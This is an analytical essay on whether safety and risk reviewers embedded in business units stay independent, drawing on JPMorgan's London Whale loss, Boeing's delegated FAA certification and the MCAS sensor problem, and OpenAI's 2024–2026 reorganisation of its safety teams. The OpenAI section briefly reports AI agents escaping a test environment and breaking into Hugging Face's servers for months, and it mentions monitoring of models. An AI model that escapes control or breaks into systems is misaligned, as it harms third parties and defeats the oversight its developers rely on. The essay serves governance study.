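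The task force found that the unit's risk function was understaffed and that some of its members lacked the necessary skills. Its risk committee met infrequently, and nobody from outside the unit regularly attended. At least some of the risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to ask hard questions or criticise the trading strategy.

The appointment of Irvin Goldman as the unit's chief risk officer in January 2012 cannot have helped. He had little experience of managing risk, and his brother-in-law had just stepped down as chief risk officer of the whole bank. Someone promoted from inside a unit can know its business well, which is one attraction of embedding, but Goldman had worked under Drew in the unit and would have had to challenge his former boss within weeks of starting the job.

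### One breach, from alert to outcome

The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The bank mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit. The breach with the clearest history involved value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. A bank that calculates VaR at the 95% level should expect to lose more than that amount on about one trading day in 20.

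In mid-January the London trades pushed the unit over its own VaR limit. They also pushed JPMorgan as a whole over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. An alert went to the bank's most senior executives, including Dimon. Dimon and John Hogan, who had just become chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. Risk staff expected a new model, then nearly ready, to lower the reported VaR.

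It did so at the end of the month. The unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million almost overnight, although the traders had not made the portfolio any safer. The drop ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. The portfolio's net size tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the face value of the debt the contracts covered.

The task force later found serious mistakes in the new model. The person who built it had never built a VaR model before, and it ran on spreadsheets that someone had to update by copying and pasting. One formula was supposed to measure a change in price by dividing the difference between the new and old values by their average. It divided by their sum instead. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is

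(110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

and the spreadsheet's calculation was

(110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every movement and made the market look half as volatile as it was.

In May the bank went back to the old model, which almost doubled the unit's VaR for the first quarter. By then the portfolio had lost well over a billion dollars and was too large to sell quickly.

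The alert identified the right portfolio within days and reached people with the power to order the traders to stop. Those people mistakenly treated the breach as a fault in the measurement, an explanation the traders also had an interest in believing. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if a model fails a safety test and the team proposes what it considers a better one. The new test is sometimes better, but the laboratory could protect itself by running both for a few months and asking someone outside the team to explain any large difference.

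### The independent staff missed it too

Defenders of embedding can fairly point out that the bank's independent staff did little better. A central group of model reviewers approved the faulty VaR model, even though regulators had told banks nine months earlier to subject their models to effective challenge. Hogan ran the central risk function when he agreed to raise the limit. According to Compliance Week, about 110 government examiners worked inside JPMorgan, but none in the Chief Investment Office.

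The board's risk committee was not well equipped to notice either. Becker found in *JP Morgan loss highlights lack of risk experts on bank committees* that only four of 73 risk committee members at 15 large banks had held senior jobs in risk management. A former chief risk officer who saw the list of JPMorgan's committee members called it "completely extraordinary".

In one case the centre produced a better warning than the embedded staff did. A February calculation, using a different measure of risk, put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the unit's head of market risk, dismissed the result as "garbage". The figure matched the eventual loss partly by luck, since it described an extreme case and was not a forecast. Even so, Weiland was best placed to find out why the number was so high, and he seems to have assumed from the start that it was wrong.

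The independent staff therefore failed too, partly because they relied on the embedded staff. Hogan was new and had a whole bank to watch. If the unit's risk managers had told him that the trades were dangerous and the new model was suspect, he would have had a reason to refuse the higher limit. The case is a better argument for giving embedded reviewers and a distant board separate sources of information than for replacing the reviewers with the board.

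Some commentators think the case has had too much attention. INSEAD Knowledge's *Perspective* argues that the loss was only 0.25% of the bank's assets, and JPMorgan still made a record profit in 2012. The bank was in no danger of failing, but that was because of its size rather than its controls. The traders could have lost much more before anyone stopped them.

### What separated the two units

The reporting line alone can't explain the difference, because risk managers in both units answered to the business as well as to the centre. Kaplan did not know whether the Chief Investment Office had used the private bank's approach. Dina Dublon, a former finance chief of JPMorgan, told him that embedded risk managers had been part of the bank's formal system since well before the financial crisis.

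Seniority is a more promising explanation. Zhikarev dealt with individual portfolio managers, each responsible for a small part of the business. Goldman and Weiland would have had to oppose Drew, whom Treasury & Risk described as one of the most powerful women on Wall Street. Kaplan quotes a risk manager at a failed British bank who compared the job to being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker".

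Past profits made Drew's unit harder to challenge. The credit portfolio had made about $400 million in late 2011 on a bet that paid off when American Airlines went bankrupt. Dimon later blamed complacency after years of success. A good record usually earns a portfolio manager some trust, but here the trust lasted while the portfolio grew into something quite different. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) conceded that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

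The private bank invested its clients' money, so a risk manager could argue that a concentrated bet would upset a client, who might leave. The Chief Investment Office invested JPMorgan's own funds and had no clients to complain. It also had no limits designed for its credit portfolio. Dimon told Congress that the limits should have been specific to that portfolio and much more detailed.

Culture probably also mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other factors. The risk managers may have kept quiet because the unit discouraged questions, or the unit may have seemed to discourage questions because its risk managers were too junior to ask them. Seniority and profits look like the most important factors, since the risk staff had recorded the breaches and the problem was the response to them. This is a judgement, because there are only two units to compare and one is known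 mainly from a favourable account.

It is also unclear whether the unit's risk managers went native in Kaplan and Mikes's sense. Weiland reacted to the $6.3 billion figure as if he had adopted the traders' view of their portfolio. But the risk managers who felt unable to ask hard questions may have had doubts and no safe way to raise them. A company could replace a reviewer who had gone native, but replacing an intimidated one would achieve nothing unless it also gave the successor more power.

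Kaplan asks whether the loss was a failure of risk staff at all. Dublon said that Dimon would blame the manager of a business before its risk manager, because a business cannot fully delegate responsibility for its risks. This rule is sensible for deciding whom to punish but less helpful for choosing whose advice to follow. It could even weaken a risk manager, since an executive who will take the blame can claim the right to decide.

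### What the bank and its regulators changed

JPMorgan replaced the unit's leaders, including its chief risk officer, and hired more risk staff. It set new limits, including some on concentrated positions, and added people from outside the unit to its risk committee. Hogan told the risk chiefs of the bank's businesses that they were independent risk managers first. The bank also recovered pay from several of those responsible, and the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, as Financial Advisor reported.

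On January 14, 2013, the bank agreed to consent orders, which are binding settlements, with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The OCC found that the bank's risk management, valuation checks, model controls, internal audit and oversight of the trades had been inadequate. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the required actions matched its own task force's recommendations and that it had already begun or finished some of them.

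In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators. One of them, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the unit's internal group for checking traders' valuations of their own positions was ineffective and not independent enough of the traders. The group's members were embedded reviewers of a kind, and they deferred to the traders even though their task was narrow and measurable.

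None of these remedies required the bank to move its risk managers out of its business units. *Executing an integrated oversight framework*, a web page for J.P. Morgan's asset management clients, still lists "Embedded Risk" as a layer of oversight, directly after the portfolio managers.

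## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Some Boeing employees have legal authority of their own, unlike JPMorgan's risk managers, who could report a breach while executives decided whether to act on it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets these Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing cannot sell an aircraft in the United States without the FAA's approval, so an employee who refuses to approve something can hold up a project. But Boeing pays these employees and can make work difficult for those who refuse.

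The FAA calls these employees unit members. Its rules treat them as legally distinct from Boeing while they do the FAA's work, and require Boeing to protect them from interference. They can withhold approval, but for years their ordinary managers supervised and appraised them, as a safety champion's would.

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers' employees because it has too few people to check every part of an airliner and the manufacturer's engineers know the product better. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

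The FAA office that oversaw about 1,500 unit members at Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. If each unit member spent only a quarter of their time on the FAA's work, replacing them would take about 375 full-time staff, eight times the size of that office. Delegating the work saved the FAA staff, but it left one FAA engineer for every 62 unit members.

The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, an update of Boeing's best-selling airliner, it increased the number of tasks it delegated from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

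Delegation is more than 50 years old, but ODA changed who chose the reviewers. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, which the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, Boeing appoints and manages its own unit members. Their questions go to the FAA through Boeing managers and advisers, which spares the agency's experts many enquiries but makes it harder for a worried engineer to reach them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that reviewers once knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

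### How many reviewers felt pressure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39% reported undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The committee's report says in one place that the 39% "perceived potential" pressure and in another that they "experienced" it. The first wording is weaker because it could include an engineer who felt uneasy when a manager mentioned a deadline.

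People who had felt pressure may have been more eager to answer, or more afraid to. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people, which would be about 13% of the unit's 1,500 members even if nobody else had felt pressure.

The survey also found that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead cited to Congress the 97% who understood how to report it. Both figures can be true, because an employee can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

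The Spokesman-Review reports that in Boeing's 2019 survey, 44% reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation. The FAA did its own interviews between May and July 2021. According to BloombergQuint, it spoke to 32 of about 1,400 unit members, and 11 voiced concerns. That is 34%, but with so few interviews, the share among all members could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%, even if the FAA chose the 32 at random.

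In the interviews, one unit member described the pressure of having to sit down with a manager and "explain why I can't approve something", according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. The employee indicated that the company then looked for another engineer who would approve it. A reviewer has much less power to block an approval if the manager can choose a different reviewer.

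In 2022 Boeing asked whether interference had changed. The Spokesman-Review reported that 49% of the engineers thought it had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had worsened. This is encouraging, but someone who had never felt pressure and someone who felt it every week could both have answered "no change". The surveys and interviews used different questions, so they can't establish a trend. They also don't show how often a unit member gave in to pressure.

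FAA staff feel pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 1,814 of the 7,147 people in the FAA's aviation safety organisation responded. Among those in the aircraft certification service, 56% believed that outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. A unit member who escalates a concern to the FAA may therefore reach someone who is also under pressure.

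### A question about one sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down on its own. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also a unit member asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." According to the House Transportation Committee, they largely dismissed the concern. A few months later Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft.

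In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept working against his adjustments. The same engineer studied the flight data and recommended investigating further, and a test pilot entered the problem in Boeing's tracking system. During the discussion another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody passed the unit member's concerns to the FAA.

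A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. On both flights, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and judged that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. But several unit members knew that one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator test and had found the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

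The committee's account of these exchanges contains no threats. The engineer asked sensible questions and colleagues gave reassuring answers, so a survey about undue pressure might have missed the problem. The engineer needed an expert outside the project to check those answers, but an international review commissioned by the FAA found that Boeing's procedures discouraged unit members from raising concerns with the agency directly.

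Another unit member had helped to keep information from the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and the unit member approved the plan.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, think better communication might have made the aircraft dramatically safer. This is plausible, since FAA engineers would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had understood it. But a draft FAA review written after the first crash found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the rules. So telling the FAA might not have been enough without a rule that made the design unacceptable.

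### New law, new managers

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. The Act also required the FAA to approve new unit members, which partly restored the agency's old role in choosing reviewers. The ban on interference is probably most useful against open threats, because it is hard to prove that a missed promotion was a punishment.

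The FAA could also fine the company. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million over violations that included undue pressure on unit members. The penalty equalled about three hours of its 2018 gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion. Boeing may have worried more about a shorter authorisation. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five and asked for improvements, including less pressure on unit members, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

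In 2021 Boeing separated the ODA administration from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members who had concerns. Unit members were now supposed to have supervisors who did not run the projects they were reviewing.

The Act also required an outside assessment, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which appeared in February 2024. The panel analysed seven surveys, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour. The review gives no new percentage for undue pressure, but it explains much better than the surveys how pressure could continue after the reorganisation.

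The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation without removing them. The main remaining opportunities were in setting salaries and furlough rankings, the order in which Boeing would temporarily lay people off. Some unit members who had raised concerns said their managers began to treat them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested.

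Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A company supervisor with power over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. As with the double reporting lines at JPMorgan, the organisation chart did not show everyone who had power over the reviewer.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether the reforms worked, but Boeing did not provide any. This is a serious gap, because the company had already surveyed unit members about pressure and could have repeated the questions every year.

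The protections also made some unit members and other engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and some said that people saw a heated argument as interference. If engineers stop arguing with a reviewer, the reviewer may lose some of the knowledge that justified using an insider.

A related problem is how much unit members should tell the FAA. The House committee wanted them to share more. The panel, however, found that FAA staff were already asking them about matters outside their delegated work, such as the control of suppliers, and told the agency to stop. Both positions make sense, because a unit member who sees a danger should be free to report it, but colleagues will be guarded around someone who has to answer any question from the regulator. The FAA could let unit members volunteer any concern while limiting what it demands from them.

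The panel also heard that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them. It recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding such disputes. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

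### What the FAA took back and returned

The FAA never ended Boeing's ODA, but it took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for two models. Every finished aircraft needs this certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

The FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in September 2025, when the two started issuing them on alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following Monday. It said that Boeing's checks and its own had produced comparable findings over eight months. The FAA had also been relaxing a limit it imposed on MAX production after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Funk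 (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit rose from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

Alternating weeks was a good test because both groups inspected the same types of aircraft over the same period. None of the surveys offers a comparison like this. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so it had a strong reason not to pressure its inspectors. The test shows that Boeing's staff can inspect as well as the FAA's, but not that they will still do so when a delivery is late. The FAA will continue its audits and inspections, and it could occasionally repeat the comparison without warning.

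The test also provides little evidence about design approval. The weakness in MCAS was part of the design, so an inspector could have confirmed that a MAX was built as specified and still missed the weakness.

### The safety record

Defenders of delegation can cite the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while making more than ten million flights a year. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, reminded foreign regulators of this record in May 2019, two months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

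The record is good evidence that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but weaker evidence for ODA. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many flying in the 2010s were approved under the earlier system, in which the FAA chose the reviewers. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control may also explain part of the record. A count of deaths on US airlines also leaves out both MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

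The House committee notes that Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and that regulators grounded both. The committee doesn't blame ODA for all their problems, and two aircraft are too few to condemn the system. Still, one would expect a weakness in ODA to appear in aircraft like these, because both contained new technology that reviewers could not judge from long experience.

### What an AI laboratory lacks

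Unit members apply published regulations, so a member who refuses to approve a part can cite the requirement it fails. The project also needs approval from someone with the FAA's authority. A reviewer in an AI laboratory usually has no legal power to withhold approval and can cite only the company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. The reviewer may have to persuade the research lead that a standard should exist before arguing that the model fails it. If Boeing's managers could pressure employees who had legal authority, a laboratory's managers can probably pressure its reviewers more easily.

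Laboratories could help reviewers by writing more detailed standards, just as fixed rules help privacy staff. But written standards can also narrow what reviewers look for, as they did with MCAS. A laboratory that gives its reviewers a list of requirements should also let them take a concern outside the project when the list doesn't cover it.

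## Safety staff moved into research teams at OpenAI

Since 2024 OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams and moved their staff closer to the people who build its models. Its executives call this integration and say it gives safety staff influence earlier in a project. Critics reply that someone who reports to a research manager has less power to delay a launch. The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs, because some of these staff researched ways to make models safer, while others judged whether a particular model was too dangerous to release.

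### Five teams in just over two years

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

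Four more changes followed, the first three of which appear in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

| Date | Team | Main work | Where the staff or work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling very capable AI | Wider research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for very capable AI | Other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Other teams |
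| July 2026 | Safety systems | Safety research and tests for dangerous capabilities | Kept together, under a vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Separate leads for each type of risk |

Counting closed teams overstates how much technical safety work OpenAI lost. The AGI Readiness team mainly gave advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, said its staff were being "distributed among other teams" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI created the mission alignment team to promote the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, though The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment. Its seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became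 "chief futurist".

Departures may have mattered more than transfers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, according to Fortune (2024).

Platformer's 2024 column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar sequence at technology companies. Executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team, some of its members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Microsoft gave a similar explanation when it cut its Ethics and Society team.

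### The argument for integration

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI after two years as head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly promised that the changes to Preparedness would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

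This argument works well for people who research safety. A researcher developing a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive users needs computing power, access to the newest models and colleagues who will use the method. The researcher is more likely to get all three inside the main research organisation. OpenAI's trouble with flattery in 2025 is an example of what can go wrong when relevant research plays no part in a launch.

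Independence matters less in this job because the researcher is helping to build the model, which is first-line work. The main danger is that a manager facing a launch will give the researcher's computing power to other work. A separate team with a promised 20% share could cite that figure if it received less. OpenAI could address the risk for embedded researchers by publishing how much computing power safety research receives each year and which safety results went into a released model.

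A risk reviewer also needs early access, but may have to tell the research managers that their model is too dangerous to release. If those managers set the reviewer's pay, the reviewer has a reason to find the evidence unclear. Heidecke's organisation both developed training methods and tested for dangerous capabilities, so the merger may have helped its researchers while making its reviewers less independent.

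Earlier access also doesn't give reviewers more time. OpenAI allowed staff only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch in 2024, according to Fortune's sources. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in The Atlantic that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson helped write the company's rules for catastrophic risk, so his view that better rules would not be enough deserves some weight.

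### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks before that date, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

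OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, and that all of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

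The two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement, in which senior staff handle separate subjects, but differ over whether those people still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

The reporting line matters more than the name. If the cybersecurity lead thinks a model is too dangerous, the objection goes to Jain and then to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Glaese may well take it seriously, but would be deciding whether to delay work in the same part of the company. Risk managers at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had a second boss outside the unit, and even that was not enough.

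Dividing the work by subject could also leave cases that span two subjects unhandled. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had escaped human control and also used hacking skills. One lead might treat such a case as a cybersecurity problem and another as a control problem, and each might expect the other to deal with it. A single team would be less likely to miss it, although Preparedness still existed during the breakout, which went on for months before anyone noticed.

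In early August, after the change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company calls critical. Supporters of the change can point out that it did not stop OpenAI from acting on a serious warning. But OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, and the company was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. A warning about a less famous danger shortly before a valuable launch would be a harder test of the new arrangement.

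OpenAI also still has a formal approval process. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. Under the company's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024. He left a few months later, which made the committee a more credible place to raise objections. It still depends on staff inside the research organisation for much of its evidence.

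### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI models are doing. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

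Korbak, Balesni and Wang each gave a different account of the company's reasons. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

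On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and external ones. They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring to a news site and said their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

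OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, the company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

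Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Wang's own version includes a specific allegation unrelated to METR, which gives OpenAI's explanation some support. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of them mishandled. Achiam, who had left the company in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that whether such a drastic step was justified depended on the kind of information involved, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

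OpenAI had been in similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document with outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive details. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, a claim she called "absolutely false".

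On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its new model until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### What a reviewer risks

The dismissals could discourage reviewers even if OpenAI was right about all three. Colleagues who don't know what the rule was, or how anyone broke it, will probably avoid anything that might resemble a violation. A reviewer might then send an outside assessor less information than the assessor needs.

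Reviewers are also more exposed than most employees because they raise concerns and handle sensitive material so often. Suppose each concern carries a 1% chance of costing the reviewer their job, and the reviewer raises 20 a year. The chance of losing the job within a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

An engineer who raises one concern a year faces a risk of 1%. The figures are invented, but they show why a risk that seems tolerable to most staff might persuade a reviewer to save objections for the worst cases.

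OpenAI needs to protect its secrets, and a reviewer who leaks them should not be immune from dismissal. A laboratory could be fairer to both sides by writing down what reviewers may share with each outside organisation and naming someone who can approve doubtful cases the same day. Before dismissing a reviewer, it could give its reasons in writing and let a board committee examine them. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommends that a bank's board approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer and that the bank disclose it publicly. That protection covers only the head of the risk function, while the people most exposed to pressure from a research team may be several levels lower.

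### Who can stop a training run at other companies

Other large AI companies publish more about who approves a model's release than about who can stop its training. Anthropic is a partial exception, because under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training decisions as well as deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together make the main judgements about dangerous capabilities, and staff can report violations of the policy to the officer anonymously. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, to the post, so the person checking the risks also had a leading role in the research. A February 2026 revision loosened an earlier commitment to pause training when safeguards fell short.

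Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, if tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, the response plan goes to a governance body such as the AGI Safety Council, which company co-founder Shane Legg leads. The framework does not name a person who can halt a training run.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, research and product teams assess the remaining risk with help from other reviewers, and a leadership team approves the model or asks for more work. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk level and the company cannot reduce the danger. Microsoft promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Under its framework, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model.

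None of these companies has published a policy that lets an embedded reviewer or a champion stop a training run. They could supply the evidence for a pause, but a senior executive or a committee would have to order it. A temporary power to pause, like the one suggested for Microsoft's Champs, would suit training runs too, because someone who works beside the researchers may notice a dangerous result before the decision-makers can meet.

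### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more precise about who should do what. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and divides responsibility for them into four parts:

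- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research and products, and to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the whole process is adequate.

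The code presumes that four assignments are sufficient, and under them the executive in charge of monitoring may not also run research or product development. A company can choose a different arrangement, but then has to show that it suits its structure and risks.

OpenAI's July merger does not fit this scheme neatly. A vice president of research and safety is a natural owner of risk, since under the code research executives should take responsibility for the dangers their work creates, but that person could not also be the monitoring executive under the presumed arrangement. The merger alone does not put OpenAI in breach, because the company could give the monitoring role to an executive outside research. Anthropic would face the same question if it relied on a Responsible Scaling Officer who also helps to run its research.

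An embedded reviewer could do much of the monitoring work as long as they ultimately report to the separate executive. A champion would be more useful to the managers who own the risk, because they remain part of the research team. Neither should provide the assurance, since both would be judging a process they took part in.

The code also asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include giving risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments, and using anonymous surveys to ask whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's surveys revealed that some employees were afraid to report pressure, which suggests that such surveys are worth doing.

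### California's whistleblower rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law would therefore probably not protect an employee who objected to a model's flattery.

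To be protected under SB 53, the employee must report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside assessors such as METR are not on the list. The law might not protect a reviewer dismissed only for telling an assessor too much, although telling a manager the same thing could be protected. California could fix this by adding assessors invited in by the developer.

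An employee who sues must first show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. It would therefore have to explain the dismissal in court, even if it had declined to explain it to reporters. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

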